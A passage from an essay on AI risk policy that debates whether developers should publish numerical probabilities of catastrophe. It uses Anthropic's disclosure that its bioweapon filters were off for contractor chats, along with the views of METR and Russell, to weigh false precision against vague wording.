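Leaders may also find it easier to give a personal guess than to approve a corporate one. A number in an official document could be used in a lawsuit or give a regulator a reason to intervene. This probably explains some of the companies' silence, though they also have real scientific reasons for it.

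### Is a bad number worse than none?

The developers' best argument against publishing a probability of catastrophe is that the figure would look more reliable than it is. Anthropic's experience with biology supports this. After extensive testing, it couldn't say with confidence which side of a threshold its models were on, and estimating the probability of catastrophe would require several further guesses. Officials might treat the estimate as a measurement and relax.

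In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Any risk calculation that assumed the filters were always on would have been wrong about those exchanges, even if the company had carefully measured how well the filters worked.

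Advocates can draw the opposite lesson from the same episode. The words "very low" would have been just as wrong if they rested on the assumption that the filters were on, and a calculation would at least have listed that assumption for an auditor to check. METR's review also supports this lesson, since a company can overstate its evidence with an adjective as easily as with a percentage. Publishing wide ranges with their assumptions is a better response to false precision than publishing a single word.

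Russell thinks a company shouldn't build a system if it can't justify any upper limit on the risk. The developers reply, in effect, that they can't wait for a calculation nobody knows how to do while their competitors carry on. Both sides accept that the risk is uncertain but disagree about who should have to stop because of it, so more careful statistics won't settle the dispute.
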